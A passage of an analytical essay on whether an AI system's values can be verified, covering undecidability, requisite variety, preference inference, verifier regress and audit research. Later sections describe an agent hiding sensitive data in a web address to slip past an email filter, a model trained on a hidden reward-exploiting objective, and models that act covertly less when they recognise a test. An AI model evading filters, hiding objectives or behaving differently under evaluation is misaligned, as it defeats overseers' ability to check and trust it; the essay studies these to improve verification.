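The proof is correct, but "verification" here means finding a consistent reading of some words. An AI could find one and then ignore it, or choose a consistent reading that nobody intended. The result also applies only to the worst case, and it needs constraints that link three terms at a time. Both constraints in Young's example link only two terms, and computer scientists have fast methods for any number of such constraints. So in easy cases like this one, a system could answer quickly and still have checked its instructions completely, contrary to Young's suggestion.

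The informational limit is that no specification fully captures an ambiguous concept such as harm. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, writes O for the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless and I for the specification, and claims that

I(O; I) < H(O).

The left side is the information that the specification carries about harm, and the right side is the total uncertainty about harm. The proof sketch assumes what it is supposed to prove, which is that O contains information missing from I. Its reason is that O lies outside the system. But the result of a coin toss also lies outside the notebook in which someone records it, and an accurate record carries all the information about the result. The data processing inequality, which Young also uses, shows only that the left side is at most the right side, so the two can be equal.

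Whether a specification of harm leaves something out is therefore an empirical question. Young suggests studying it by measuring how much people disagree about a set of medical cases and how well a system predicts their judgements. In an invented example, the uncertainty is 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4, or half. A gap of that size is plausible for a word as contested as "harm", but not for a requirement like "the power never exceeds 100".

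Young responds to both limits by restricting what a machine can physically do. Hardware would limit the machine's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software commands, just as a circuit breaker trips on excess current whatever anyone intends. The float switch works the same way. But such limits depend on working hardware. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, notes that faults and attacks can corrupt sensors, timing or motors, push a machine outside its physical limits, and keep it from reaching a safe state.

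Young leaves the formal connection between the three lines of work to future research, and asks whether limits on a machine's actions could make checking its interpretation tractable. Such limits sometimes could, for instance if they left only constraints between pairs of terms. More often they would make some checks unnecessary. If a robot arm can't press hard enough to injure anyone, we can rule out crushing without checking how it understands "injure", although it could still hand someone the wrong medicine.

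### How a remedy for one limit affects the others

Restricting a machine also makes it less useful. McCann (2026) analyses this trade-off for AI agents in *The Two Boundaries*. An agent's expressiveness boundary contains everything it can do, and its governance boundary contains everything the rules cover. Problems arise when the agent can do something the rules don't cover. Developers can avoid undecidability by restricting agents to a simpler language, but the agents can then do less.

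Limiting an agent's actions to get around undecidability can leave it without requisite variety. Suppose an agent looks after a server with nine kinds of fault, each of which needs its own repair. If the agent can write any script, it may be able to repair all nine, but no algorithm can check every script it might write. If it has only three approved commands, its developers can check each one thoroughly, but under the conditions of Ashby's law at least three different outcomes will remain, so some faults won't be fully repaired. If the restriction cuts the chance of having enough responses from 0.8 to 0.4, the overall chance in the earlier calculation falls from 0.512 to 0.256.

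The developers can check and approve six more commands, or they can accept that the server will stay switched off until a technician arrives when the agent can't repair a fault. Either option works well if the nine faults are the only ones. If new kinds of fault keep appearing, the list of commands is never complete, and with a fixed list the server will spend more and more time switched off. The conflict between checking and usefulness is therefore mild for a narrow task but serious for an assistant that people want to use for everything.

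McCann, who works for the company Mashin, proposes avoiding the conflict by separating computation from action. An agent can still compute anything, but it can act only by submitting a structured request, such as "send this email", to a checkpoint. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the checkpoint because it examines the request, not the program behind it.

This ensures that a check takes place, but not that it is a good one. McCann describes an agent with access to email, a database and a web browser. A filter checks its emails for sensitive information, so the agent puts the information in a web address instead. Under McCann's design, the browsing request would also go through the checkpoint. But the checkpoint would stop the leak only if its policy could detect the information, which the agent might have encoded, or banned all browsing after the agent had read sensitive data. The ban is easy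 to enforce but would block many harmless searches, so the agent would again lose some of its usefulness. McCann accepts that a system built this way will faithfully enforce a bad policy. McCann also reports a proof that a combination of governed parts is itself governed, but this doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the example of the three pumps, the tank overflows even though every pump responds correctly to its switch.

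McCann's case against ordinary monitoring uses the same multiplication as the example with three obstacles. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1% chance of being uncovered, the chance of at least one uncovered action is 63% after 100 actions and more than 99.99% after 1,000. But an agent that uses only the covered ways will never reach the gap, and one that is looking for the gap may find it much sooner. An uncovered action may also be harmless.

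Changes in what people want create a different problem, because a proof that a system meets a fixed requirement loses value when the requirement changes. If users come to prefer an independence of 0.42, a proof that the AI assistant's independence never exceeds 0.3 guarantees a limit they now find too strict. In Young's example, a robot's designers later add emotional harm to the list of harms. A proof that covers only the old list doesn't show that the robot avoids emotional harm.

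Developers can prepare for some of these changes. If the last line of the heater controller compares the suggested power with an adjustable limit L instead of 100, one proof covers every value of L, so people can change the limit without a new proof. A proof about the assistant could cover every level of independence in the same way. But that proof would not help if users began to care about something else, such as whether the assistant flatters them.

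People's reactions can also add disturbances. When a website blocks certain kinds of misinformation, some users look for new kinds that it doesn't block. In Ashby's table, each new kind that gets through is a new row, and the website may need a new response to it. That response then needs checking, so a social reaction can make the other two problems harder.

### Three remedies and their costs

Each limit has its own remedy, and each remedy can make another problem worse.

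| Limit | Remedy | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Restrict the design until one proof covers every situation | Fewer useful responses |
| Requisite variety | Coarsen the goal, so that one response deals with many disturbances, or add responses | A coarser goal may leave out things people want, and added responses need checking |
| Social reflexivity | Revise the requirement repeatedly | Each revision may call for a new proof or new responses |

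The remedies may be compatible despite these drawbacks. The water tank combines all of them. The switch restricts the pump, the goal is only to prevent an overflow, and the owner can move the switch if a smaller tank replaces the old one. Nobody has shown whether the remedies can be combined for a general-purpose assistant.

Engineers already have a way to state assurance that depends on such choices. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes claims that hold only under stated conditions, for example that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. Another kind of claim adds that the system will detect when it has left its tested limits and then stop, do less or hand over to a person. Agarwal similarly wants anyone making a safety claim to specify which of soundness, completeness and tractability they give up,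 and what the remaining guarantee does and does not cover. To account for social reflexivity, developers would also need to state whose requirement the claim uses and when they will ask those people again.

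## Does it follow that an AI system's values cannot be verified?

Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, Ashby's law is about outcomes, and social reflexivity is about beliefs and forecasts. None of the three is about values, so the combined thesis needs one more bridging premise to support a conclusion about an AI system's values. Which premise it needs depends on what "values" means.

### Three things "values" can mean

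Values can be a pattern in behaviour. In this sense, an assistant values honesty if it tells the truth in a wide range of situations, including some where a lie would be easier. This meaning fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and goals in order to predict what it will do. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", in which we try to find out what people want so that we can satisfy them. If a friend always arrives twenty minutes late, we can predict his arrival without knowing whether he doesn't mind being late or misjudges how long the journey takes, but we need to know which it is to help him.

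A value can also be an internal state that produces behaviour, such as a stored goal. A system could have such a state even if it has never been in a situation where the state visibly affects its behaviour.

Finally, "values" can mean a standard a system should meet, as in "human values". Whether that standard is right is not a fact about the system.

The combined thesis mixes these meanings. In premise 1, verification means establishing that the system's behaviour will satisfy human values, so the premise is about behaviour and a standard. But the conclusion is easily read as the claim that nobody can know what an AI "really wants", which is about an internal state.

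Rice's theorem doesn't support that reading. If one thermostat program stores the number 20 as its target and calculates the heating from it, while another looks up the heating in a table, the two can give the same output for every temperature. They then compute the same function, but only one has a stored target. Having a stored target is therefore not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, and anyone who can read the two programs can see which one has it. Some other questions about internal states are undecidable, such as whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a certain state. Large neural networks are also harder to read than a thermostat program, but Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether research will overcome that difficulty.

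If two assistants would act identically in every possible situation, they pose the same risks to people who use them without modifying them, even if they differ internally. Evaluators examine a system's internal states because they can observe its behavior in only some situations, and those states may indicate how it will behave in others.

### Why behaviour and simplicity don't fix preferences

The same behaviour can fit very different preferences, which is a more direct obstacle than Rice's theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by watching what she does. They describe the person with a reward function R, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes.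 A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the behaviour the AI observes.

Suppose she always chooses tea over coffee. Two explanations are:

- She likes tea better, and she picks the drink she likes more.
- She likes coffee better, and she picks the drink she likes less.

Both predict tea every time. In fact, every reward function fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always picks tea.

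Preferring the simpler explanation of someone's behavior hardly helps to distinguish what she wants from what she wants to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes the planner p and the reward function R together. If (p, R) fits the behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again. Describing the reversed pair takes only a few more symbols, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

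It might still favour one of them slightly. If the reversal adds ten bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, the ordinary explanation starts out 1,024 times as probable as the reversed one. But this depends on the programming language. In one where "pick the lowest" is the basic instruction and "pick the highest" takes ten extra bits, the reversed explanation has the advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

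They also describe three pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows her habits mechanically. In the second, she wants only to perform exactly the actions she does perform. The third reverses both parts of the second, so she wants to avoid exactly those actions but always chooses what she wants least. Given a description of her behaviour, a program needs little more to construct any of the three.

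More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. Acting on a wrong guess could also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI does in this position, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

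### What has been answered

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable explanation has to contain a lot of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and centuries of work have produced no simple theory of rationality.

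None of this proves the conjecture. An explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate very complex behaviour. The argument also seems to apply to physics. A "law of nature" that just lists every event fits all observations, and physicists haven't found a complete theory either, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Still, this objection doesn't apply to the reversed pair. It also matters less in physics which of two descriptions we choose if both give the same predictions, whereas an AI that acts for someone who chose tea has to know which drink she likes.

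Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences, so people must already share such assumptions.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An AI that doesn't know how people misjudge time might conclude that she wanted to miss it. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way for similar tasks. That doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person plans almost optimally or that the AI knows the person's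 goals on some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents that had various biases and moved around a small grid.

In the experiments, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network's planning errors outweighed the gains. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. So added assumptions can remove the ambiguity in principle, but someone has to supply them, and these experiments didn't make a strong case for learning the rest from data.

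Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a greater problem for learning human values than for checking an AI. Someone who knew everything an AI would do in every situation could look for harmful actions directly, without working out its preferences. Knowing everything people would do isn't enough to learn what they value, because they want an AI to do things they would never manage themselves. The theorem therefore mostly affects how to find the values an AI should be checked against. An evaluator checking an AI has the more ordinary problem of having seen only a finite number of its actions.

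She also has evidence beyond behaviour, because developers can inspect a network's parameters and training data. Nothing in them is labelled as a preference or a belief, so someone still has to decide which parts of the network count as each. But she may not need to decide this to find a mechanism that leads to harmful actions.

### Inferring a language model's objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of inference to language models. They trained a model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from pairs of outputs. Each pair contained the trained model's and the original model's continuations of the same prompt.

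The method represents a text by a list of numbers φ and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ. If Δφ is the difference between the two texts in a pair, the probability that the trained model prefers its own text is

P = σ(α θ·Δφ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and α is a fixed number. The method doesn't settle on one set of weights θ. It estimates a probability distribution over them and updates it with each new batch of pairs. A wide distribution means that many objectives still fit.

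If we change the signs of both α and θ in the formula, P stays the same, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. We rule out the reversal by requiring α to be positive, which is the normative assumption that the model tends to produce what it prefers. That assumption is reasonable here because training rewarded the model for doing so, but the data alone couldn't establish it.

Bou and colleagues take a steadily narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and a widening one as a warning that the assumptions may be wrong. But their formulas imply that the distribution can't widen if the fitting procedure finds the best fit. For each weight, the new variance then satisfies

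1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + c,

where c is never negative. The distribution would therefore narrow even if the assumptions were false. Suppose the model prefers formal language in letters and avoids it in jokes. If half the pairs are letters and half are jokes, the method can become more and more certain that formality doesn't matter to the model at all.

Two of their other checks are more informative. One is to search for prompts on which the remaining candidate objectives disagree, so that the auditor knows not to rely on the estimate there. The other is to retrain the original model with the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues report that this reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, but they could make that comparison because they had chosen the true reward themselves. An auditor facing an unknown objective could not. The experiment is good evidence that the method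 can recover a simple, known objective from short texts, but weaker evidence that it would find a complicated one.

### Three standards of verification

Whether anyone can verify an AI's values also depends on the standard of verification, which could be a general algorithm, a proof about one system, or empirical evidence. The table shows how each of the three results bears on these standards when "values" means a pattern in behaviour.

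| Standard | Undecidability | Requisite variety | Social reflexivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General algorithm | Rules it out for every semantic property that some programs have and others lack | No bearing, because an algorithm that gives a verdict isn't regulating anything | May leave no settled requirement for the algorithm to apply |
| Proof about one system | Leaves it possible, though no single theory proves every true statement about programs | Matters only if the proof relies on a regulator, which must then have enough useful responses | Leaves the proof valid, but people may stop caring about what it proves |
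| Empirical evidence | No bearing on whether tests are informative | Little bearing on the verdict, but it matters for repairing the failures that tests miss | Can change people's answers when evaluators ask whether they approve of the system |

Only one of the nine cells contains an outright impossibility, and it covers only behaviour.

If values are an internal state, proving that a system has a certain goal requires a definition of what counts as having it, and researchers have not agreed on one for neural networks. If values are a standard, a proof can show that a system meets a written version of it, but not that the written version is right. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. That problem would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

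### Who verifies the verifier?

A different argument against verification doesn't depend on any of the three results. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) discusses the possible checkers of a proof, including mathematicians, communities of mathematicians, computer programs and hypothetical superintelligences. Any of these can make mistakes, so each checker needs another to check it, and so on without end. Since the chain never reaches a checker whose correctness is guaranteed, Yampolskiy concludes that no proof or program is 100% certain. He calls this result more general than Gödel's incompleteness theorem but doesn't prove a theorem to support the comparison.

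Brcic and Yampolskiy later base unverifiability on Rice's theorem, but the 2016 paper lists the theorem only among further obstacles, alongside very long proofs and hardware failures. The regress doesn't depend on the theorem, because checkers could make mistakes even if every property of programs were decidable.

Yampolskiy argues that an AI can't be verified because it can serve as a verifier, and verifiers can't be verified. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator can't be verified, because it can check sums. The argument therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to AI systems or their values.

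Because of the regress, we can't require every checker to have a guarantee before its verdict counts, but we can still use defeasible evidence, which supports a conclusion that new information could overturn. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. Suppose a proof has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and each checker misses a wrong proof 10% of the time but never rejects a correct one. If three checkers independently approve the proof, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 1 in 2,000. This doesn't require checking each checker, only a rough estimate of how often they fail, which we can get by giving them proofs with known errors.

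Yampolskiy accepts that confidence can keep rising in this way, and says that probabilistic methods should provide as much assurance "as we are willing to pay for". This is too optimistic if the checkers share a weakness. If there is a 1% chance that a wrong proof contains an error of a kind that none of them can detect, even a million approvals leave about a 1 in 200 chance that the proof is wrong. This could be a serious problem if AI systems check one another, since systems trained on similar data may miss the same errors. The remedy is to use different kinds of checker, such as a small proof-checking program alongside human experts, because adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't help.

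So the regress supports Yampolskiy's claim that verification is never completely certain. But when he concludes from this that superintelligence is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe", he is again requiring verification to be certain. He applies a more sensible standard to his own argument when he ends by saying that it isn't guaranteed to be correct "but probably is".

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

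An AI could do some of the checking, which raises the question of what a trustworthy AI checker can achieve. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that a system can't have all three properties in their title. They define them strictly:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
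- A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof adapts Turing's argument about the program D. A system A judges whether programs always stop, and it always gives an answer. A program G runs forever if A answers that G always stops, and otherwise stops at once. If A is accurate, it can't answer that G always stops, so G does stop. People who trust A can follow this proof, but A can never give the correct answer about G.

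In this version, people don't need to trust A, because they can run G and watch it stop. Trust matters in the general version, where the program accepts infinitely many inputs and nobody could try them all.

The result depends heavily on the definition of human-level reasoning. A system that solved every other problem people can solve would still not meet the definition because of G. G also doesn't show that people can do something no machine can. A second AI that assumed A's accuracy could give the same proof, though Panigrahy and Sharan could then build a similar program for the second AI. They say that their systems may solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that the theorem doesn't rule out a system with all three properties under more relaxed definitions.

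They do relax accuracy by letting a calibrated system state a probability that a program stops, as long as that probability is within 0.25 of the true one. They prove that for any calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system always abstains. However, this calibration has to hold for every program, so the proof doesn't apply to a system whose probabilities are only right on average for the programs people actually give it.

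The argument also has a version with a time limit. For any limit T, there is a program that people who trust A can prove won't stop within T steps, but A itself has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. This version involves no infinity, so the fact that real computers are finite is no objection to it. But it still concerns a program designed to contradict A.

None of this implies that people cannot verify A. The theorem assumes that A is accurate, and it allows people's trust in A to rest on proofs, tests or both. It does imply that a completely accurate AI checker will sometimes abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to semantic properties in general, so the checker will sometimes abstain even about whether programs do harm.

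### Proofs that leave the system's values open

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general framework for AI systems with safety guarantees. Its world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, its safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and its verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of verification, because the proof is about one system.

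The proof can only be as good as the world model. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues that it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that such a model must include. They add that if engineers allow for everything that might happen, the verifier may raise so many false alarms that it becomes useless. This objection is strong for an assistant that talks to millions of people, but weaker for a controller with one valve. The output filters of Melo and colleagues and McCann's checkpoint avoid it by guaranteeing only that what leaves the system is checked.

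Such proofs don't establish a system's values, in the sense of an internal state. The proof about the heater controller holds regardless of how the procedure that suggests the power level works. This is an advantage when the requirement is easy to write down, because the designers don't have to know the system's values. Such proofs are less useful for an assistant that people want to trust with decisions nobody has specified in advance.

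### Auditing language models

For those decisions, evaluators have to rely mostly on evidence. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well auditors can find a deliberately hidden objective. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. This included exploiting the reward models' known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

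Three of the four teams found it. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour, and interpretability, which means studying the computations inside a network. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, whereas the others also had its parameters and training data. This fits the argument about underdetermination, since the extra kinds of evidence let those teams distinguish between explanations that behaviour alone left open.

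One exercise with four teams can't show how often audits succeed. The researchers had also planted the objective, and the training data contained documents about the errors it exploited. An objective that arose by accident might leave fewer traces. Still, the exercise shows that evidence can sometimes reveal a system's objective, and researchers can repeat it with better-hidden objectives to measure how reliably auditors find them.

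Developers can put such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Almost any safety case that relies on tests assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

That assumption is doubtful for some language models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information that matters to the user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

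But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be undergoing an evaluation. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness caused models to act covertly less often, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

More tests of the same kind don't solve this. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the tests. The tests will then show a rate of about 1%. Ten thousand more tests will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be about a fifth of the true rate.

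None of the three results predicts that a model will behave differently when it notices a test. Undecidability doesn't explain it, because a table with two entries, one for tests and one for real use, can give different outputs for each, and every question about such a table is decidable. Requisite variety doesn't explain it either, because an evaluator can have enough possible verdicts and still be wrong every time. Social reflexivity seems closer, since the model responds to being observed, but it concerns people's reactions to beliefs and forecasts, and we can't infer from it whether a given model notices tests or what it does when it notices. Researchers had to find that out by experiment, and they can also measure whether more realistic tests, evidence from inside the network and records of actual use reduce the error.
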